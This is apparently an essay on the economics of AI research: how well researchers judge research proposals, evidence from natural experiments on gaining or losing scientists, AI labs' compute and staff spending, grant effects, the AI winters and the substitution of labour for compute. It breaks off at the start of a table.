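A few researchers may have much better taste than others, but a laboratory can only hire them for it if someone can identify them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, studied a related question by asking ten safety researchers to judge proposals for AI safety research. The researchers had six months to four years of experience and came from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

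Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 68 percent of the time when the first researcher was strongly confident. Agreement across all confidence levels was only 49 percent after the discussions, so discussion alone does not explain the rise. Strongly confident preferences had already matched 59 percent of the time before the discussions. The increase from 59 to 68 percent could be due to chance, because the 68 percent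 figure comes from only 65 comparisons.

Recordings of the discussions helped explain the disagreements. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21 percent, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. More careful reading would fix the misunderstandings but not the other two kinds of disagreement.

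For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77 percent of the time, which they treat as a human expert's accuracy. A stricter method, which uses only pairs that another researcher scored in full, gives 83 percent but covers 50 of the pairs. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time. Most other models did no better than chance, although each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

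Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the researchers' choices can't be checked directly, but how often they agree gives a rough idea of their accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77 percent would then correspond to an accuracy of 87 percent, agreement of 68 percent to 80 percent, and agreement of 53 percent to 62 percent. But researchers who share a mistaken belief can agree often and still be wrong. The proposals also all came from one model, so they may have been more alike, and harder to rank, than ideas from different people.

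Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, judge research by its later influence. They rank papers by how quickly they collect citations and ask whether AI models can predict which approaches will succeed. Ranking by citations avoids relying on agreement among a few experts, but an author's fame can also attract citations.

Picking talented people is harder than picking good proposals, because able researchers sometimes have poor ideas. A physicist whose Q is 2.5 times a colleague's writes the better-cited paper only about three times in four. If the same held for proposals, a judge who picks the better of two proposals 62 percent of the time would prefer the abler researcher's proposal 56 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38). To identify the abler researcher with 90 percent reliability, that judge would need roughly 110 independent comparisons, each with new proposals. A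 judge with 80 percent accuracy would need about 17. A long track record might provide that much evidence, but an interview or a single application would not.

### Best results or average quality

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher's average quality matters little. He judges researchers by the best five works of their career, such as training the best model, starting a new line of research or creating a widely used benchmark. A researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing one seminal work every few years. Wei knows of outstanding researchers who give terrible presentations, and of one who would probably fail a basic coding interview. He contrasts researchers with football defenders, who can lose a match with a single mistake. His argument seems to contradict Shockley's account, in which skills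 multiply, unless colleagues make up for one another's weaknesses.

Judging researchers by their best work can reverse their ranking. In the table below, the value of each researcher's projects is lognormal. The steady researcher's log values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adventurous researcher's have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Value of projects | Steady researcher | Adventurous researcher |
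|---|---|---|
| Median project | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Average project | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Typical best of 50 | 3.1 | 5.8 |

The adventurous researcher does worse on most projects and on average, but their best project is worth nearly twice as much. The Q model cannot represent this difference because it assumes luck varies by the same amount for everyone.

Wei concludes that interviews are especially bad at finding such people, because interviewers penalize gaps in knowledge and miss exceptional strengths. But a laboratory that hires someone for one famous discovery may also misjudge them, because in the Q model a scientist's best result depends far more on luck than their average result does.

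Wei's argument rests on his own experience, and successful researchers are easier to notice than people with the same weaknesses who failed. He warns of a similar problem when he says people who copy a famous researcher cannot tell which habits are worth copying. His view that failures do little harm also depends on the size of the experiments. A laboratory can tolerate dozens of failures if each uses only a few chips. If it can run just ten large experiments at a time, every failure takes the place of another experiment, and a researcher who is usually right becomes much more valuable.

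## What a field gains or loses with its researchers

A laboratory that hires an excellent researcher gains that person's work, but the field may gain more or less. It gains more if the newcomer's ideas make other people more productive, and less if the newcomer takes a post that an equally good person would have filled or solves a problem that somebody else was about to solve. Economists can't tell from individual records which happened, so they have looked for natural experiments in which scientists suddenly left or joined a field.

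### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

In 1933 the Nazi government began to dismiss scientists from German universities because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome. Allied bombs later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used both events to compare the loss of people with the loss of physical capital. Neither the dismissals nor the bombs depended on how productive a department was, so the departments that escaped give a reasonable idea of how the others would have done without these losses.

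When a department lost 10 percent of its human capital (its scientists and their skills), its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the drop persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and only temporarily. Dismissing star scientists did much more damage, which Waldinger attributes to their importance in attracting other successful scientists.

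The lasting damage suggests that universities cannot always replace a scientist with someone equally good. If they could, departments would have recovered from the dismissals as they did from the bombing. The fourfold difference in the short run is weaker evidence that people matter more than facilities, because 10 percent of a department's scientists may cost more than 10 percent of its facilities. When a budget is well spent, the output lost by cutting an input by a given percentage is proportional to that input's share of spending. A department that spent four times as much on people as on facilities would therefore lose about four times as much output from a 10 percent cut in people as from a 10 percent cut in facilities. In AI, where salaries may be only a third of the cost, the same reasoning implies that losing 10 percent of the chips would be worse than losing 10 percent of the staff.

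The figures also cover only German departments. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did.

### The collaborators of scientists who died

A scientist who dies, unlike one who emigrates, is lost to every department. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, all aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They started with a list of about 10,000 leading scientists, of whom 248 had died suddenly or after an illness. They excluded the 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming, since those colleagues might have changed their plans beforehand. On average, the remaining scientists died at 57, having published 139 papers and worked with 47 coauthors who held posts at American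 medical schools.

Azoulay and colleagues matched these coauthors with coauthors of stars who had not died. The matches were at a similar career stage, with similar output up to the year of the death and a similar history of working with their star. After the death, the bereaved coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent relative to their matches and did not recover. If all 47 coauthors were about equally productive, that loss equals the work of two to four people, in addition to the star's own.

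The data give little support to two possible explanations for the fall. One is that the star left a gap in a team. The people working with the star at the time should then have suffered most, but their output fell only a little more, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The other is that coauthors lost the benefit of the star's influence over grants and journal editors. But coauthors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, did no worse than other coauthors, and neither did the stars' former trainees.

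Coauthors lost more if their work was closely related to the star's, or if the star was among the most heavily cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas that they could not replace.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that after a star scientist died, people who had never worked with the star published markedly more in the field, so the coauthors' loss is not necessarily the field's.

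### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that gaining outstanding scientists can hurt their colleagues, even if losing them does too.

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from those in the West. The authorities read their letters and made them get special permission to publish abroad. The two groups came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of them emigrated, including 336 to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008, those 336 published 27 papers each on average, while the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study averaged 7.

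Borjas and Doran compared Americans who had worked in the same fields as the Soviets with Americans who had not. Almost nobody had foreseen the collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. The comparison group also gained little from Soviet ideas, since only 5 percent of the references in the most American fields were to papers in the most Soviet ones.

The measure of overlap was the correlation between the fields an American mathematician had published in and those Soviet mathematicians had published in. After 1992, an increase in the correlation from zero to one was associated with 0.13 fewer papers a year. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of what the average American mathematician published. Few had close to complete overlap. Among the ten Americans with the most papers, the highest correlation was 0.63. At a correlation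 of 0.3, the predicted loss is about 10 percent.

The figures for complete overlap are extrapolations, and the one for citations is not believable because it implies a loss of about 330 citations over the period, six times as many as the average American mathematician received. The direction of the effect is more certain, because it appears with all three measures of overlap that Borjas and Doran tried and in a simple graph. Before 1990, the Americans with the most overlap were publishing slightly more each year, and those with the least were publishing slightly less. Afterwards, output fell sharply among those with the most overlap.

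Americans in Soviet fields also became less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more of them moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. Students of the émigrés did better than other students at the same universities. But students whose American advisers worked in Soviet fields did worse, and their losses outweighed the gains.

For the United States as a whole, the émigrés' papers roughly made up for the ones that Americans no longer wrote. The 336 émigrés published an average of 27.2 papers each, or about 9,100 in total. If Americans wrote that many fewer, they lost about 0.3 papers each, a drop of 4 to 5 percent. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total number of papers.

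### Why the results differ

Universities had a limited number of posts for mathematicians. In 1991–92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13 percent of new faculty jobs in American mathematics, and unemployment among new holders of American doctorates reached 12 percent. Someone who loses a research post because a better mathematician arrived will publish less, however useful the newcomer's ideas are. The coauthors in the star-death study faced no such competition, as they kept their posts but lost a source of ideas.

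The studies also followed different people. A star scientist's coauthors mostly benefit from the star, while rivals mostly compete with the star for jobs, grants and readers. A study of coauthors will therefore tend to find that stars help other scientists, and a study of rivals the reverse. Both can be right, and the net effect on a field depends on how much coauthors gain and rivals lose.

Working on the same subject seems to matter more than working at the same university. Borjas and Doran cite Waldinger's earlier finding that scientists who stayed in Germany did not become less productive after star colleagues left, although the stars' doctoral students did suffer. The departments' output could still fall, because they lost both the dismissed scientists and the people those scientists would have attracted. The star-death study only partly supports shared projects as the reason American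 coauthors suffered when German colleagues did not. The coauthors shared a topic with the star, and those with a recent joint project lost hardly more than the others.

A short study could mistake a temporary disruption for a permanent loss. Bombed departments recovered, so a study of only the first years would have overestimated the importance of their buildings. But the mathematicians' losses lasted, and on two of the three measures of overlap they were larger in 2000–2008 than in the 1990s.

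Counting papers may also understate what the Soviet mathematicians contributed. If journals print a fixed number of pages, even the best newcomers can't add to the total, and a better paper that replaces a worse one counts as no gain. There is good evidence that useful knowledge reached American mathematicians. The share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, and even papers from before the collapse gained attention. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor knew of work that could help him solve it.

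AI laboratories can create new jobs as long as investors will pay for them, so a new researcher doesn't have to take someone else's job. But research compute is limited, so the new researcher's experiments may displace a colleague's.

### Diminishing returns to researchers

Even with no limit on posts, research has diminishing returns. Researchers duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ in the idea production function, and the easy discoveries run out, which lowers φ. To see the effect of duplication, suppose a field has 100 undiscovered results, and each researcher finds one of them at random each year. Fifty researchers will find about 40 different results in a year, 100 will find 63 and 200 will find 87. The first doubling raises the yield by 60 percent, and the second by only 37 percent.

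The 100 researchers then start to run out of results to find. If they publish the 63 they found and search among the remaining 37, they will find about 34 in the second year, roughly half as many as in the first.

A funder can reduce duplication by spreading the work over more time, because duplication depends on how many people search at once. In the example, 100 researchers find about 98 results in two years, whereas 200 researchers find 87 in one. A slower search doesn't prevent exhaustion, which depends on how much the field has already found. The same arithmetic would apply to AI agents that work as extra researchers, particularly if they are copies of one model and tend to have the same ideas.

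Computer chips are the best-known example of research becoming harder. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. They counted researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so their measure covers equipment as well as staff.

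Chips were still a good field to invest in. Output that doubles every two years grows about 35 percent a year on a logarithmic scale, while research effort that rises 18-fold over 43 years grows 6.7 percent a year. The return to research is therefore 35/6.7, or about 5, compared with 1 for AI algorithms in Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration. So a field can need many more researchers to keep progressing and still have a higher return to research than a younger, more fashionable one.

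Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages. The number of transistors on a chip grew about three million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher was adding far more transistors at the end of that period than at the start. Research became less productive only in the sense that each researcher contributed a smaller percentage improvement. That is usually the relevant sense for AI, because algorithmic efficiency is itself a ratio.

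### Papers every ten years, compute every two

In AI, compute has grown much faster than the number of publications. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents each doubled about every ten years over several decades, while the computing power available in the United States doubled about every two. They explain the 5:1 ratio by the contribution of researchers, using a standard formula from economics:

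output = productivity · K^0.2 · L^0.8

K is the country's stock of computing power and L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts. If L stays the same, doubling K multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Output doubles after five such doublings, which take ten years.

In this account, one percent more researchers would raise output by 0.8 percent, and one percent more compute would raise it by only 0.2 percent. Compute has still produced most of the growth in output, because it has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Douglas and Verstyuk therefore conclude both that Moore's law has driven progress in AI and that people underrate the importance of researchers.

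Strictly, the 5:1 ratio follows only if the number of researchers does not grow. If that number had doubled every 20 years, output would have doubled about every seven years instead of every ten. Papers and patents mostly lie above the model's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one, as we would expect if the formula makes output grow somewhat too fast.

Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponent of 0.2 from American companies that sell research and development services, not from AI data. These companies pay about 80 percent of their value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) to employees, and Douglas and Verstyuk attribute the remaining 20 percent to capital. This method is valid only if markets are competitive and managers combine staff and equipment in the best proportions. It also assumes that AI research uses people and machines in the same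 proportions as these companies, and the answer changes a great deal if it does not.

| Source of compute's exponent | Exponent | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development services | 0.20 | 10 years |
| Whole US economy | 0.45 | 4.4 years |
| Cost of training AI models, if salaries are a third | 0.67 | 3 years |

The table assumes that compute doubles every two years and that the number of researchers stays the same. The last row uses the salary share that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and treats everything other than salaries as compute.

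Results on AI benchmarks have in fact doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, according to Douglas and Verstyuk's index of 8,858 pairs of tasks and data sets. That might mean the exponent should be higher. But they assumed that AI's share of the country's computing power stayed constant, which it clearly did not. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equaled 3 percent of American investment in computers in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022. With an exponent of 0.2, compute would have to double every six or seven months to explain the benchmark results. A study they cite found that the compute used to train leading models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. The number of papers still rose much more slowly than that growth in compute would predict.

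They also assume that research productivity has no trend. If ideas became harder to find, compute may matter more than the exponent suggests. An exponent of 0.4 with a 7 percent fall in productivity each year would also make output double every ten years. The model's close fit to the number of papers and patents doesn't show which explanation is right, because almost any two series that grow steadily for decades will fit each other well. The 5:1 ratio is better seen as a consistent account of the long-run record than as a measurement of what one more researcher adds.

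### When researchers leave for industry

Papers are also becoming a worse measure of what AI researchers do, because more researchers work for companies. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, summarises a study that linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to employment records at the Census Bureau. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Young researchers accounted for most of the recent growth in moves from universities to industry, joining large, established firms and companies in information and professional services.

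The pay gap widened at the same time. In 2015 dollars, earnings for the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. It is unclear from the summary whether these figures are averages for the group or the minimum needed to be in it. Compared with similar researchers who changed jobs within academia, those who left universities for good went on to earn 63 percent more, write 65 percent fewer papers a year and receive 530 percent more patents. The patent increase is less dramatic than it looks, since the chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

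Comparing researchers who moved to industry with academics who also changed jobs separates the effect of going into industry from the disruption of changing jobs. The comparison does not account for researchers choosing whether to leave. Those who had already lost interest in publishing, or who had an invention to sell, may have been more likely to move to industry.

The shift to industry would lower the number of papers even if everybody worked as hard as before. If all industry researchers write 65 percent fewer papers than university researchers, an increase in industry's share of researchers from 48 to 68 percent reduces the average per researcher by 19 percent. Over 18 years, that is only about 1 percent a year, far too little to explain why benchmark results grew so much faster than the number of papers.

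The papers that company researchers do publish tend to have more influence. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, found that papers with company involvement at the leading AI conferences received 115 citations on average, compared with 38 for the rest. Most of that gap arose because companies work with better researchers. To allow for this, Yue took 3,965 people who held university and company posts at the same time, and compared the papers each wrote with their company team to those they wrote with their university team. The company papers received 12 to 44 percent more citations, after adjusting for differences between fields. They were also more likely to be among the most cited, and the advantage was greater at companies with more resources. But company teams moved the same researchers towards commercial topics, such as language processing, and away from problems in medicine and physics.

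If the same advantage applied to people who left universities altogether, it would not make up for their lower output. With 35 percent as many papers and 44 percent more citations per paper, they would receive about half as many citations as before. Their employers may gain a great deal from their unpublished work, but researchers elsewhere can't build on it until they learn of it some other way.

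## What funding buys

AI companies spend money to hire researchers away from universities, but they spend even more on computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58 percent of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

A shrinking share of that compute serves customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, reports that the company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September. At that rate, Anthropic spends more than $2 million a year per employee on research and internal compute, counting lawyers and sales staff among the employees.

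### Where a research dollar goes

A company's final training run produces the model it releases. Before that run, researchers test ideas in smaller experiments, generate artificial training data, and train models that customers never see. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI's 2024 compute spending was divided by comparing reports of the total bill with the likely cost of training the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. By this estimate, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. The remaining 90 percent went to experiments and other development work.

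Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these figures to check whether OpenAI was unusual. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations it needed:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of that speed achieved) × price per chip-hour

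A chip of the type assumed here can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training usually achieves only 15 to 35 percent of that. At 25 percent and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 operations takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million. The cost could plausibly range from $1.2 million with efficient training on cheap chips to $5.6 million with inefficient training on expensive ones.

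Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models' final runs lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, but this is too low because total spending still includes the research behind those models. Epoch AI's data also show MiniMax spending almost the same amount on research compute in nine months of 2025 as Denain and Wu use for the twelve months ending on the same date. If the nine-month figure is right, the twelve-month total should be higher and the final runs' share lower.

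These are shares of spending, and shares of computation would differ. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix a fault, whereas engineers keep them busy during a final run. If experiments got half as much computation per dollar as final runs, OpenAI's final runs would account for about 18 percent of its computation, compared with 10 percent of its spending.

Including salaries gives a rough breakdown of all research spending. The table combines Denain and Wu's shares with Epoch AI's figures for staff and research compute at the two Chinese companies. Epoch AI has no comparable staff figure for OpenAI, so the bottom row uses an estimate that salaries are a third of the cost of training models.

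| Company | Staff | Experiments and other development | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 25 cents | 58 cents | 17 cents |
| Z.ai | 28 cents | 63 cents | 9 cents |
| OpenAI, if salaries are a third | 33 cents | 60 cents | 6 cents |

The staff column for the Chinese companies covers every employee, so it overstates what they pay researchers. The staff and final-run figures also cover slightly different periods. Even so, more than half of the money in each row goes to finding out what works. A competitor that learns what works could repeat the result for much less.

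The table leaves out purchased data, such as examples written by paid experts, because Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what laboratories spend on data. Everything other than compute and staff made up 27 percent of total expenses at MiniMax and 15 percent at Z.ai. Those shares include data purchases, unless the companies record them elsewhere, as well as marketing, rent and other costs. The cost of generating artificial data is counted as compute, so even a complete list of purchases would understate what data cost.

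Estimates based on leaked figures can also be far off. Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, Epoch AI used press reports to estimate the company's 2025 spending on everything except compute at $2.9 billion. The prospectus implies about $5.3 billion, although differences in accounting may explain part of the gap.

### When extra money raises pay

More money buys proportionally more research only if prices, including researchers' pay, stay the same. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared national household survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers with changes in federal research spending. Pay rose significantly when spending did, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work depended on the defence budget. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy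 achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, because they count higher salaries as more research.

How much of an increase in salary spending goes into higher pay depends on how many more people will do the work when it pays better. Suppose the number of researchers rises in proportion to wage^ε, where ε is the elasticity of supply. Salary spending is the wage times the number of researchers, so it rises in proportion to wage^(1+ε). If ε is 1, doubling salary spending raises both pay and the number of researchers by 41 percent. If ε is 0.25, it raises pay by 74 percent and the number of researchers by only 15 percent.

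A single laboratory can avoid a shortage of skilled staff by hiring from its rivals, but the field as a whole has to attract people from other work or train new ones, which takes years. Staff numbers at frontier laboratories are growing two- to threefold a year, which suggests that the laboratories can still find many more people, though some of the newcomers would otherwise have done AI research at a university. The shortage is probably worst for people who have already run very large experiments, since few organisations can afford to give anyone that experience.

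Goolsbee's result applies less directly to a budget that goes mostly on chips. The price of computation tends to fall, so growth in spending can understate growth in a laboratory's research compute. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the price of computation fell by a quarter, spending 80 percent more would buy 2.4 times as much compute. But laboratories in a hurry can pay more for chips too. Anthropic buys extra compute at short notice when demand exceeds what it has, and Tom's Hardware reports that this usually costs more per unit.

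Researchers need to adjust budgets for input prices before using them to measure research effort. Cunningham and colleagues give the rule that growth in effort equals growth in spending minus growth in input prices, with each price weighted by its share of the budget. No ready-made price index fits AI research, because wages and chip prices move in opposite directions.

### Grants that replace other money

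New funding can also replace money that researchers would have received anyway. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) looked for this effect in applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers score each application, and the agency generally funds the best-scoring ones until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff are very similar, and which side they land on is partly luck, so a difference in their later output should be due to the grant.

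The agency sometimes funded applications out of order, so some applicants above the line got no grant and some below it did. Jacob and Lefgren therefore divided the difference in publications between applicants just above and just below the line by the difference in their chances of getting a grant. For example, if crossing the line raised the chance from 20 to 70 percent and added half a paper on average, the estimated effect of a grant would be 0.5/0.5, or one paper.

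Jacob and Lefgren found that a grant of roughly $1.7 million led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. This implies that a borderline applicant would have published about 14 papers without it. The economists' explanation is that rejected applicants found other funding. Those applicants could also improve their applications and try again. In a separate study of NIH fellowships for recent doctoral graduates, Jacob and Lefgren again found about one extra paper in five years, but that was a 20 percent increase, and the fellowships cost much less.

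In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied whole areas of medical research rather than individual applicants, and found a larger benefit. Most NIH institutes specialise in particular diseases, while the agency's review committees specialise in scientific subjects and judge applications for several institutes. The agency converts the committees' scores into rankings, and an application's rank depends partly on what else its committee happens to review. Two equally promising combinations of disease and subject can therefore receive different amounts of money.

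Azoulay and colleagues used these accidents to estimate the effect of public money on patents held by drug and biotechnology companies. They linked each grant to the papers it supported, and those papers to the patents that cited them. An additional $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents. About half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, so a study limited to the original disease would have missed much of the benefit.

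A patent and a paper are not worth the same, so the two costs cannot be compared directly. The studies also answer different questions. Suppose the NIH funds Ann and rejects Bob, who then wins the only grant a private foundation can offer. If Ann and Bob produce equally good work, comparing them would show no effect from the NIH grant. But without that grant, the foundation could have paid for only one of them, so the public money added a whole project that a comparison of applicants cannot detect.

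Azoulay and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they count the total for a research area, which includes the work of Ann, Bob and anyone who builds on their results. They also count benefits to companies, while Jacob and Lefgren count only the applicant's own papers and citations. The small effect on applicants is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the NIH closed. Similarly, an AI company that one investor turns down may get the money from another, but nobody would replace the money if all investors lost interest at once.

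### Smaller returns to larger budgets

Funding has diminishing returns even when it adds to total spending and leaves prices unchanged. Researchers across a field duplicate work and exhaust ideas, and each laboratory has a limited number of promising experiments. If a laboratory ranks its experiments well and the nth best is worth 1/n as much as the best, then the top 100 are worth 5.2 times as much as the best one and the top 200 are worth 5.9 times as much, so doubling the budget adds only 13 percent to the total value.

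Experiments that need a minimum budget are an exception. A laboratory that can afford only half of a large training run may learn little from it, so the money for the other half would be unusually valuable.

All three effects can apply to the same grant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a government gives $100 million to a field that already spends $100 million, and companies respond by spending $30 million less. Total spending then rises by 70 percent. If prices rise by 15 percent, research effort rises by 48 percent. If λ, the elasticity of discoveries to effort, is 0.6, a grant as large as the field's original budget leads to only 26 percent more discoveries a year.

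### The AI winters

AI has had two periods of large funding cuts, now called AI winters. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the science in British universities. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, he argued that AI had not produced the major results its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. He had a higher opinion of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, and criticized general-purpose robots most harshly.

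The council then cut its support sharply. The University of Edinburgh, whose robot Freddy could assemble a toy car from a pile of parts, lost much of its robotics work. Smaller efforts continued at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Edinburgh researchers helped turn Prolog, a programming language based on logic, into a practical tool. Geoffrey Hinton finished a doctorate there and later became one of the main developers of neural networks, the approach behind today's language models. In 1983 the British government started the Alvey Programme, which put large sums into computing research, including AI.

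The second winter followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many of them ran on costly specialised computers, and the market for those machines collapsed around 1987 as cheaper general-purpose computers matched their performance. In 1987, Jack Schwartz took over the computing office at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and cut spending on AI. Roland and Shiman describe the episode in *Strategic Computing* (2002), their history of the agency's main AI programme. The cuts included work on an autonomous vehicle, but work on speech recognition continued. In 1989, Yann LeCun's team at Bell Laboratories, funded by the telephone company AT&T, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits.

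These cuts are much worse natural experiments than the dismissals in Germany. Funders cut AI because they were disappointed with its results, and whatever caused those results may also have slowed progress afterwards. Britain can't be cleanly compared with the United States, because DARPA had reduced its support for open-ended AI research in the early 1970s. Researchers who lost funding could emigrate, find another sponsor or describe their work as something other than AI. There was also no measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index to show how far the best systems had fallen behind.

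The estimated delay depends almost entirely on what else was holding the field back. Suppose the Lighthill report halved British AI research for ten years. If discoveries rise in proportion to effort, Britain lost five years of progress. If λ is 0.6, it lost about 3.4. If neural networks had to wait for faster chips in any case, the cuts may hardly have delayed them. If Britain did a tenth of the world's AI research, halving that work for a decade would set the world back about six months, even with proportional returns.

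### What researchers say they lack

To find out what limits research, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed people in the United States who build, develop, study or maintain AI systems. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who finished, 67 percent worked in universities and 29 percent in industry.

Ninety percent of respondents said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to the success of the project that had contributed most to their field. Only 52 percent said this about large amounts of compute, and 51 percent about unique data. These answers are weak evidence of what adding more of each would achieve, because respondents rated the factors separately and almost any research project needs skill.

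Gelles and colleagues also asked respondents what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled. Fifty-two percent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43 percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute.

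People may avoid ideas they cannot afford so early that they would not describe them as rejected projects. One respondent deliberately chose projects that needed little compute, and said there were several lifetimes' worth of them. Someone who does this can truthfully report having enough compute. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough in future, especially the academics among them.

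Gelles and colleagues ran the survey from late spring to July 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Newer spending figures suggest that frontier laboratories differ from the typical respondent, because they put most of their research money into compute. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says it has consistently had less compute than its customers wanted. This fits the worries of the heavy users in 2022, but a large compute bill does not prove that compute is a laboratory's scarcest resource. Chips may cost more than salaries, and an excellent researcher may be impossible to find at any price.

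The choice between hiring programmers and buying compute has also become less clear, because a laboratory can now get more programming done by running AI models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though the share must have started at 1 percent or less to grow that much.

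## Whether talent and computing power can replace each other

AI models can now do some of a laboratory's programming and may eventually do much more of its research. How much that would speed up progress depends on whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which determines how the rule F in the idea production function combines research compute K with research labour L.

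### A formula for substitution

The usual choice for F keeps σ constant whatever the amounts of K and L. With equal weights it is:

F(K, L) = [½ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K and L are multiples of their starting amounts, so research effort F begins at 1. The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but it approaches √K · √L as σ approaches 1.

Suppose a laboratory gets ten times as much labour and no more compute. If σ is 2, the inner exponent is ½, and effort rises to (½ + ½ · √10)², or 4.3 times its old level. If σ is 1, effort rises to 3.2 times its old level. If σ is 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and effort rises to 1/(½ + ½ · 1/10), or 1.8 times its old level. In this last case, adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, so effort can never exceed twice its old level.

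| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 900 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
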